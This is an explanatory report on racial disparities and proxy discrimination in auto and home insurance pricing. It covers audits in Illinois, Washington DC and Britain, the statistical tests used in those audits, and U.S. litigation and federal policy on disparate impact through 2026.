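ProPublica answered that its results were similar for 43 other driver profiles, and that differences between each insurer's losses and the state average were unlikely to produce such a consistent racial pattern. It also found one filing in which an insurer, Nationwide, disclosed its own losses in California. Using those losses instead of the state's raised the disparity at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. This evidence is useful but covers only one company. Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017) reprinted a point-by-point defence by ProPublica and Consumer Reports.

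Later industry figures come from slides by Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, which compare minority neighbourhoods with others using what appear to be loss ratios from APCIA. The figures for minority and other neighbourhoods, respectively, were 66% and 63% in Missouri, 70% and 66% in Texas, 55% and 54% in Chicago, and 57% and 58.5% in the rest of Illinois. If these are loss ratios, minority neighbourhoods paid slightly less relative to their claims in the first three places and about 2% more in the rest of Illinois, which makes a general overcharge of 10% or more unlikely. But the figures average over all drivers, so careful drivers in minority neighbourhoods could still be paying too much while others there pay too little.

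Neither side's figures could show whether insurers were using proxies. ProPublica found a gap in prices that average claims did not explain, but such a gap can have causes other than proxies. In California, insurers with few customers in a zip code may combine it with its neighbours to get enough data. ProPublica thought this could lower prices in some high-risk zip codes, and if most of these are white, a racial gap will appear without anyone inferring race.

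### Thirty-four Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker reanalysed the Illinois quotes from 34 insurers across 923 zip codes, again for the teacher with the Camry. Quotes averaged $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. This is a 35% difference, although insurers' claims costs per car were only 12% higher in those 104 zip codes.

For each insurer, Huang and Hooker ran a regression that controlled for the state's claims cost in each zip code and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 charged more in majority-minority zip codes than in white ones of comparable risk. The gap ranged from $34 a year at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

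The paper is mainly about how certain an auditor can be of such results. Standard errors usually measure random variation in the outcome, but a pricing formula has none, since the same customer gets the same quote every time. The regression still misses some prices because the insurer's formula is more complicated, and the misses may be larger in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others. The usual standard error assumes they are equally large everywhere. Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which uses the actual miss for each quote. Depending on the insurer, this made the standard error of the racial gap up to 31% smaller or up to 78% larger, but every gap remained statistically significant.

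The correction made much more difference to the proxy test, in which Huang and Hooker checked whether the coefficient on the state's claims cost shifted when they added a zip code's minority status. The variance of a shift is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients without and with the trait. The paper describes the standard practice as treating the two estimates as independent, which drops the last term. But both come from the same quotes, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If each has a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the shift is about 1.4, not 14.

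With this correction, the standard errors fell by 92% on average. The usual formula found no significant shifts, while the corrected one found all 34 significant. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, for example, the shift went from 1.3 standard errors to 15.7. Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if the coefficient also shifts by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. Sixteen insurers exceeded it. (Two passages in the paper give 17, but the results tables list 16.)

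The corrected formula matters only to a regulator that tests whether a shift is significant. Colorado's draft has no such test and would flag all 34 anyway. The FTC avoided the problem in 2007 by repeatedly drawing random samples of its data and fitting both regressions to each sample.

### What the Illinois shifts mean

The 34 shifts add little information to the 34 price gaps. The formula for a shift multiplies the insurer's price gap by the association between an area's claims cost and its minority status. That association is the same for every insurer because they all quote for the same zip codes, so any insurer with a gap also has a shift. In the paper's tables, each shift is about 9% of the insurer's gap, with both in logarithms.

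The 10% threshold also leads to some odd results:

| Insurer | Price gap | Shift | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 7.4% | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | No |

The test flags USAA Casualty but not State Farm, although State Farm's racial gap is more than twice as large. The test measures the shift as a percentage of the original coefficient, and State Farm's quotes rise nearly four times as steeply with the state's claims cost. So an insurer can pass with a large racial gap if its prices follow that cost closely.

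Huang and Hooker tested only one factor because the public data contain no other rating factor. Elsewhere in the audit, they treat the same factor as the legitimate measure of risk. Flagging it as a proxy wouldn't tell a regulator which of the insurer's own factors to remove. The test also uses price as its outcome rather than claims. The results are therefore better evidence of unexplained price gaps than of proxies. Huang and Hooker present them to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer.

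Their test for the gaps is more useful. An insurer passes only if the data show that its gap is small. If the margin of error is too wide to tell, the result is "insufficient information". The small life insurer that Colorado's test did not flag, with 400 white and 100 Black applicants, would get that result, because its measured gap is 6 points but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.

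All 34 Illinois insurers failed. To pass, an insurer's gap had to be less than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio between prices in the two kinds of zip code had to stay between 0.80 and 1.25. The paper attributes both limits to Colorado, but the 0.80 ratio comes from employment law and does not appear in Colorado's draft. By that ratio alone, half of the insurers would have passed.

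The gaps depend on how well the state's figures measure risk. The figures date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and they cover all drivers and insurers. Imperfect figures can create a gap even when prices match risk exactly. Suppose the true cost is $200 in minority zip codes and $160 elsewhere, and every insurer charges the true cost. If half the variation in the state's figures within each kind of zip code is random noise, the regression will give those figures half the weight they should have. It will attribute only $20 of the $40 difference to risk, and the other $20 will look like bias.

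Random noise probably doesn't fully explain the gap in Illinois, because it should average out across many zip codes. If quotes were proportional to claims costs, they would be about $41 higher in minority zip codes, not $126. A systematic error, such as one caused by coverage limits, might explain more of it. The insurers could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing their claims data.

### Actual premiums in Washington, DC

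A regulator can obtain much better data. The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) required auto insurers to submit actual policies from 2019 to 2021, and the consultancy ORCAA estimated customers' race with BIFSG. DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, which covers policies with one driver and one vehicle, gives average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers, $722 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers and $705 for white drivers.

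The $326 gap between Black and white drivers fell only to $271 after ORCAA controlled for age, driving record, coverage limits, marital status, the age of the car and several other factors. Location could not explain the rest, because the District doesn't let insurers price by territory. DISB suspected credit scores and discounts for things like home ownership, but had not collected data on them. None of the insurers reported checking factors for racial bias before using them.

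Among the policies with usable claims data, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. They paid $314 more, and their losses were $355 higher. A regulator who applied the cost reading of Colorado's statute would probably find the premium gap lawful. NAMIC said the study did not support the idea that insurers were discriminating unfairly, while the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) called for changes to the market.

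DISB wrote that there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers were riskier behind the wheel. That is hard to judge from claims alone, and the report suggests other reasons for the higher losses. Wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs without claiming, and are more likely to have safe parking and drive on well-maintained roads. But the insurer would still have to pay for the higher losses.

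The study therefore measures a disparity but does not establish whether proxies caused it. DISB says it did not set out to test individual rating factors. It proposes a future "balancing test" that would allow a factor if its value in predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race. To run that test, DISB would need the credit scores and other factors missing from this study and would have to predict claims with and without race, as the FTC did.

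### The British "ethnicity penalty"

In Britain, consumer advocates and the regulator reached very different conclusions about a similar gap. Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* estimated that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more than white people for car insurance, which the charity called an "ethnicity penalty". It reported the same gap a year later. In a 2024 analysis of 20,495 people who had sought debt advice, it put the difference at £307 after controlling for gender, age, income and disability, but not for claims or location.

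The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published its own study in December 2025 (Croucher, 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*). In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues started with 12.6 million policies and kept 6.1 million after removing unsuitable records. They matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of a small local area, usually with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then compared premiums after controlling for the insurer's estimate of expected claims, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and features of the policy.

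Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from ethnic minorities and the unexplained difference was among the largest, the gap fell from almost £300 to £28 on a premium of £627. The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly explained" the differences in price.

This is strong evidence that insurers were not charging people in minority areas much more than their own models predicted those people would cost. It is much weaker evidence about proxy discrimination, because the predictions might depend on proxies. In the parking example, the insurer charges exactly what it predicts, so a study that compared customers with the same predicted cost would find no gap in premiums between the groups.

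The choice of control also helps explain why the gaps in Illinois look so much larger. Huang and Hooker controlled for a risk measure from outside each insurer's model, so anything the model added to the price could appear as a gap. Barakov and colleagues controlled for the model's own prediction, which removes the effect of any proxy in that model.

Barakov and colleagues also found that actual claims costs were generally higher in areas with more minority residents, so the difference the models predicted was real. This does not rule out proxy discrimination, because the insurer's predictions in the parking example also match average claims. To look for proxies, the FCA would need the rating factors that insurers use in their models, which it did not have in full. It could then predict actual claims from those factors, with and without local ethnicity, and measure how much each factor's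 effect changed.

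## Whether courts and federal policy leave room for such rules

In the United States, a customer who suspects that a model uses proxies could sue and ask the court to order the insurer to hand over its records, but only if a law allows the claim. State insurance law generally doesn't allow disparate impact claims, so the most important cases rely on the federal Fair Housing Act of 1968, which bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Many courts apply the Act to homeowners' insurance because few people can get a mortgage without a policy. It does not cover auto, life or health insurance.

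### The steps of a claim

In 2015 the Supreme Court decided *Inclusive Communities*, a case about where Texas had placed subsidised housing. It ruled five to four that people can sue under the Fair Housing Act over disparate impact without proving intent. But the Court set what Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) calls "safeguards" against abusive claims. For example, a plaintiff who shows a racial gap must also point to a policy that caused it.

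The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had issued a rule in 2013 that divides a claim into three steps, as ABA Banking Journal (2023) explains:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice, with a less discriminatory effect, could serve that interest.

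Suppose an insurer charges Black homeowners $1,900 a year on average and white homeowners $1,600, and it uses a vendor's risk score built from credit and purchase data. If the gap would fall from $300 to $130 without the score, the score causes $170 of it, and a customer can challenge that part. A customer who showed only the $300 gap would probably lose at the first step. The housing group that won in the Supreme Court later lost in the trial court because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

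The insurer would then show that the score predicts claims, which is usually easy. At the third step, the customer might reply that roof inspections predict claims equally well and add only $40 to the gap. Fagan gives a similar example from lending. A bank predicts defaults from surname changes and the number of joint accounts, which are predictive only because they reveal divorce. A divorced applicant could win by showing that another fact, such as military service, predicts defaults equally well without revealing marital status.

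As Prince and Schwarcz warned, this step is much harder when the proxy is accurate. In the parking example, the insurer could argue that the discrimination-free price serves its interest less well because it is less accurate. The customer could return to the second step and argue that charging for group membership is not a "nondiscriminatory" interest. That argument fits the rule's wording, but no court appears to have decided an insurance case on this basis.

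### When state insurance law blocks a federal claim

Home insurers can also rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a defence that landlords and lenders lack. Under that act, the Fair Housing Act cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance, because it does not specifically mention insurance. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that a federal statute can still apply if it does not directly conflict with state insurance law, frustrate a declared state policy or disrupt the state's system of regulation. A federal law can therefore add a penalty for something the state already forbids.

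Courts have ruled differently because the claims and state laws before them differed. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Chicago let customers sue an insurer for deliberately avoiding Black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee, because Wisconsin law also banned the practice. But the court warned that "risk discrimination is not race discrimination". In 2003 another appeals court allowed a challenge to Allstate's credit scoring because the insurer had not identified any state law that the case would impair. In 2008 a third court blocked a disparate impact claim over home insurance prices in Missouri, reasoning that federal judges would have to second-guess rates that the state supervised.

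The outcome of *Ojo v. Farmers* depended on Texas law. The Texas Supreme Court concluded that the state allowed credit scoring despite its racial effect, so the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the federal claim.

A state can shield insurers from federal law by approving a factor regardless of its racial effect, whereas restricting proxies makes a federal claim easier to bring. For example, a Fair Housing Act claim over external consumer data would probably not conflict with Colorado's 2021 statute, though the insurer could argue that the claim interfered with how the commissioner enforces that statute.

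### HUD's rule and the insurers' lawsuits

Insurers have challenged HUD's rule in court since it appeared. NAMIC and the American Insurance Association sued in Washington, DC, and the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, now part of APCIA, sued in Illinois. Both cases have continued through several changes of policy.

In 2014 Judge Richard Leon ruled in Washington that the Fair Housing Act did not allow disparate impact claims, but the Supreme Court held the next year that it did. A court in Illinois considered narrower arguments in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al* (2014). The insurers wanted exemptions for homeowners' insurance, and the court told HUD to explain better why it had refused. HUD explained in 2016 that it preferred to handle conflicts with state law case by case, an approach it later defended as consistent with the McCarran-Ferguson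 Act, according to the National Law Review's *Reinstated HUD Rule Makes It Harder for Insurers*.

The first Trump administration tried to narrow the rule. Its 2019 proposal, described in *Locked Out by Big Data* (Schneider 2020), would have protected companies from liability for an algorithm if its inputs were not proxies for race, or if a third party had built or verified it. An insurer could have used the first defence for a model made of many weak signals, since no single input would look like a proxy. The second could have covered many of the scores that vendors sell. HUD adopted a revised rule in September 2020, but a court in Massachusetts suspended it before it took effect. In March 2023, under President Biden, HUD restored the 2013 version.

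The lawsuits then resumed. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), NAMIC argued that the rule would bring "an avalanche of litigation" over legitimate practices, including some that state regulators require. Judge Leon rejected all four of NAMIC's claims in September 2023 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case*, 2023). The following March, in *PCI v. HUD*, Judge Pallmeyer (2024) upheld HUD's refusal to exempt risk-based practices. The rulings denied insurers a blanket exemption in advance, but neither judge found that any insurer had discriminated.

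The insurers appealed both decisions. Fourteen states, including New Hampshire, supported them in the Illinois case, according to the New Hampshire Insurance Department (2024). These states wanted their own regulators to keep making decisions about actuarial pricing. In the Washington case, eighteen Democratic attorneys general argued that state law gives insurers no blanket protection from federal claims, according to the State AG Report.

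At a January 2025 hearing in the Illinois case, one appeals judge found it odd that the insurers' challenge would require "a 50-state survey", according to Law360's *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Adrianne Todman, et al* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. HUD asked to pause the Washington appeal soon after President Trump returned to office.

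In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete the rule and leave disparate impact to the courts. It reopened the proposal for comments in August and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Deletion would probably end the insurers' lawsuits, since there would be no rule to challenge, but it would not end disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act itself, and people can sue under the Act without HUD's help. HUD accepts that its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations".

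Customers would still be worse off, because each court would have to decide the burdens of proof for itself, and a customer whose case HUD declines to pursue would need to find a lawyer. HUD has already told its staff to prioritise intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

### Huskey v. State Farm

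The main test of these principles on an insurer's algorithm concerns claims handling rather than pricing. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined as a plaintiff. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, they allege that State Farm uses a program to predict which claims might be fraudulent and that the program is biased against Black customers.

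The plaintiffs' statistics compare how State Farm handled claims from Black and white homeowners in several states, including Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin. The original complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), reports that Black customers were more likely to need extra documents, needed more contact with employees and waited longer for approval. The plaintiffs want to represent Black customers who had to provide additional paperwork, dealt with claims handlers at least three times or waited more than a month. According to Courthouse News, State Farm responded that it was committed to treating customers fairly and promptly paying what it owes.

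These figures describe differences in treatment but cannot identify the cause. For example, a gap could arise without any fraud score if Black customers claimed for water damage more often and those claims always required more documents.

Judge Virginia Kendall nevertheless let part of the case proceed in September 2023. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). Plausibility is a much lower standard than proof. She dismissed two claims, one because the plaintiffs had not alleged that State Farm made their homes unavailable, and the other because the section they cited does not cover insurers. The surviving claim concerns discrimination in services connected with housing. Kendall also rejected State Farm's McCarran-Ferguson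 defence, but said this could change as the case developed.

The plaintiffs then struggled to get evidence about the alleged tools. In February 2024 another judge, Sunil Harjani, noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left statistical data on the whole class for a later phase. The plaintiffs had sent subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the data firm Verisk, but the court put these on hold while State Farm sought a protective order. In January 2025 the court granted the order and refused to compel State Farm to produce more material. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued.

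### The federal turn against disparate impact

HUD's proposal follows President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025. The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to review their rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. So did the Department of Health and Human Services, whose change took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations*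 (2026).

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed a long-standing "effects test" in April 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

None of these changes repeals a state insurance law. A president can tell federal agencies what to enforce, but cannot cancel a state statute or overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. HUD states in its January proposal that the change would not affect state law. The health department's change could affect health insurers that receive federal money, but a life or auto insurer in Colorado has the same duties under state law as before.

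The order could still threaten state rules through the courts, because it told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability. But in September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, covering housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

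### The order against state AI laws

Trump issued a separate order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband funding (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*). The order criticised Colorado's 2024 AI law, since replaced, for banning algorithmic discrimination.

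The order does not override state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state rule conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Levy found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order by June 2026. The White House promised not to target laws that protect consumers. A state could describe its insurance rules that way, though the administration might disagree if a rule penalises racial gaps.

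The threat to broadband money could influence states even if nobody goes to court. A legislator considering a test for auto insurance prices might decide that the test isn't worth the risk of losing a large grant.

Congress could do more than the president to override state AI laws, and the administration has asked it to do so. But a general statute might not apply to insurance because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Insurers use that act to resist federal disparate impact claims, but it could also protect a state's own test for proxies. It does not protect the test from an equal protection challenge under the Constitution.

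### Measuring race and adjusting for it

In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*. Under that ruling, a government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. Opponents of disparate impact rules argue that tests for racial gaps also lead to treating people differently by race.

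The constitutional rule applies only to governments, so a private insurer does not violate it by testing its own model. But other civil rights laws forbid insurers from treating customers differently by race, and many states ban the use of race in pricing. If a state orders an insurer to adjust its prices, a customer could also challenge the order under the Constitution.

| What the insurer does | Does a customer's own race change their price? | Does information about race affect the model? |
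|---|---|---|
| Measures the racial gap and reports it | No | No |
| Chooses the model with the smaller gap | No | Yes, in the choice |
| Uses the discrimination-free price | No | Yes, in the calculation |
| Gives one race a discount | Yes | Yes |

A rule that only requires insurers to measure racial gaps is the easiest to defend. An audit doesn't change anyone's price, and mortgage lenders already have to collect the data needed for one. The strongest objection is to how insurers might respond to an audit. In its August proposal, HUD (2026) argues that the risk of liability "coerced" organisations it funds to consider race and perhaps use it to change their results. HUD also criticises arbitrary racial categories, and that criticism could apply to Colorado's draft, which puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders into one group.

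That objection is more persuasive against a fixed penalty than against a duty to report. An insurer fined whenever its gap exceeds 5% has a reason to manipulate prices until the gap is 4.9%. An insurer that only has to report the gap does not have that reason, and a regulator can investigate the cause before demanding changes. The Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that liability based on statistics alone could raise serious constitutional questions, and it told courts to prefer race-neutral remedies.

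The Mortgage Bankers Association made a similar argument when it sued New Jersey in September 2026 over the state's new disparate impact rule, claiming that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A ruling for the lenders could encourage insurers to challenge state tests in the same way.

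The law is less clear on choosing the model with the smaller gap. Defenders of that choice point out that both models treat customers alike if their permitted facts are the same. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions criteria that officials had adopted for a selective Virginia high school partly to increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. On the other side, the Court ruled in 2009 against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

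But the Court did not object to employers considering racial effects while they design an exam. By analogy, an insurer probably faces less legal risk if it compares the racial effects of models before quoting any prices than if it cancels existing prices because of their racial pattern. The analogy is imperfect, since insurers update their models regularly and most customers renew.

The hardest case is the discrimination-free price, under which people who park off the street in the parking example pay $500 instead of $440. A customer in group A could object that the insurer used data on group membership to charge them $60 more. Supporters would reply that the original price was lower only because the model treated off-street parking as a sign of belonging to group A, and that the correction removes this advantage for customers in both groups.

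Both descriptions are accurate. Fagan explains that favouring one group for limited university places disadvantages another, and insurance has a similar trade-off when total premiums must stay the same. If the groups are equally large, the correction raises group A's average price by $36 and lowers group B's by the same amount. But the correction doesn't aim for equal averages, so it is easier to distinguish from the racial balancing HUD objects to than a rule requiring everyone to pay the same would be.

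If a court decided that the correction did classify people by race, the state would have to show that no less race-conscious method could prevent the discrimination. Fagan notes that this resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, because both involve looking for a better way to reach the same goal. In the parking example, that might mean adding mileage to the model. No court appears to have ruled on these questions for insurance prices. A discount for customers of one race, by contrast, would almost certainly be unlawful.

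### Who can sue, and with what evidence

Most state insurance laws leave enforcement to the commissioner. Colorado's 2021 statute is in a part of the state's insurance code that generally gives private parties no right to sue. Policyholders there can sue an insurer that unreasonably delays or denies a claim, but that right does not help someone whose premium depends on a proxy. Courts in many states also apply the filed-rate doctrine, refusing to award damages over a price that an insurer has properly filed with its regulator.

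California gives the public a larger role. Under Proposition 103, anyone can take part in rate proceedings and challenge the commissioner's decisions in court, which is how unmarried drivers contested the use of marital status. But a California appeals court ruled in 2010 that customers cannot challenge a rate the commissioner has approved in a civil lawsuit. State civil rights laws may offer another route, though an insurance regulation can limit those laws, as it did when the unmarried drivers lost their case.

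A customer who can sue still has to find evidence before seeing the model. They can collect online quotes, as ProPublica did, read whatever rate filings the state makes public, or survey other customers. These sources may show a gap between groups but rarely show its cause, because the insurer holds the claims data, inputs and code. The insurer may seek an order limiting disclosure or claim that its bias tests are privileged legal advice, and the vendor may object that its model is a trade secret. In Colorado, the insurer's filings with the Division are also confidential.

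If the court orders disclosure, the most useful material would be individual records of every input, price and claim, with names and addresses so that an expert could estimate race. The expert could then predict claims with and without race, as the FTC did. The customer would also need access to the insurer's model, to rerun it without the suspected proxy and show how much of the gap that proxy caused.
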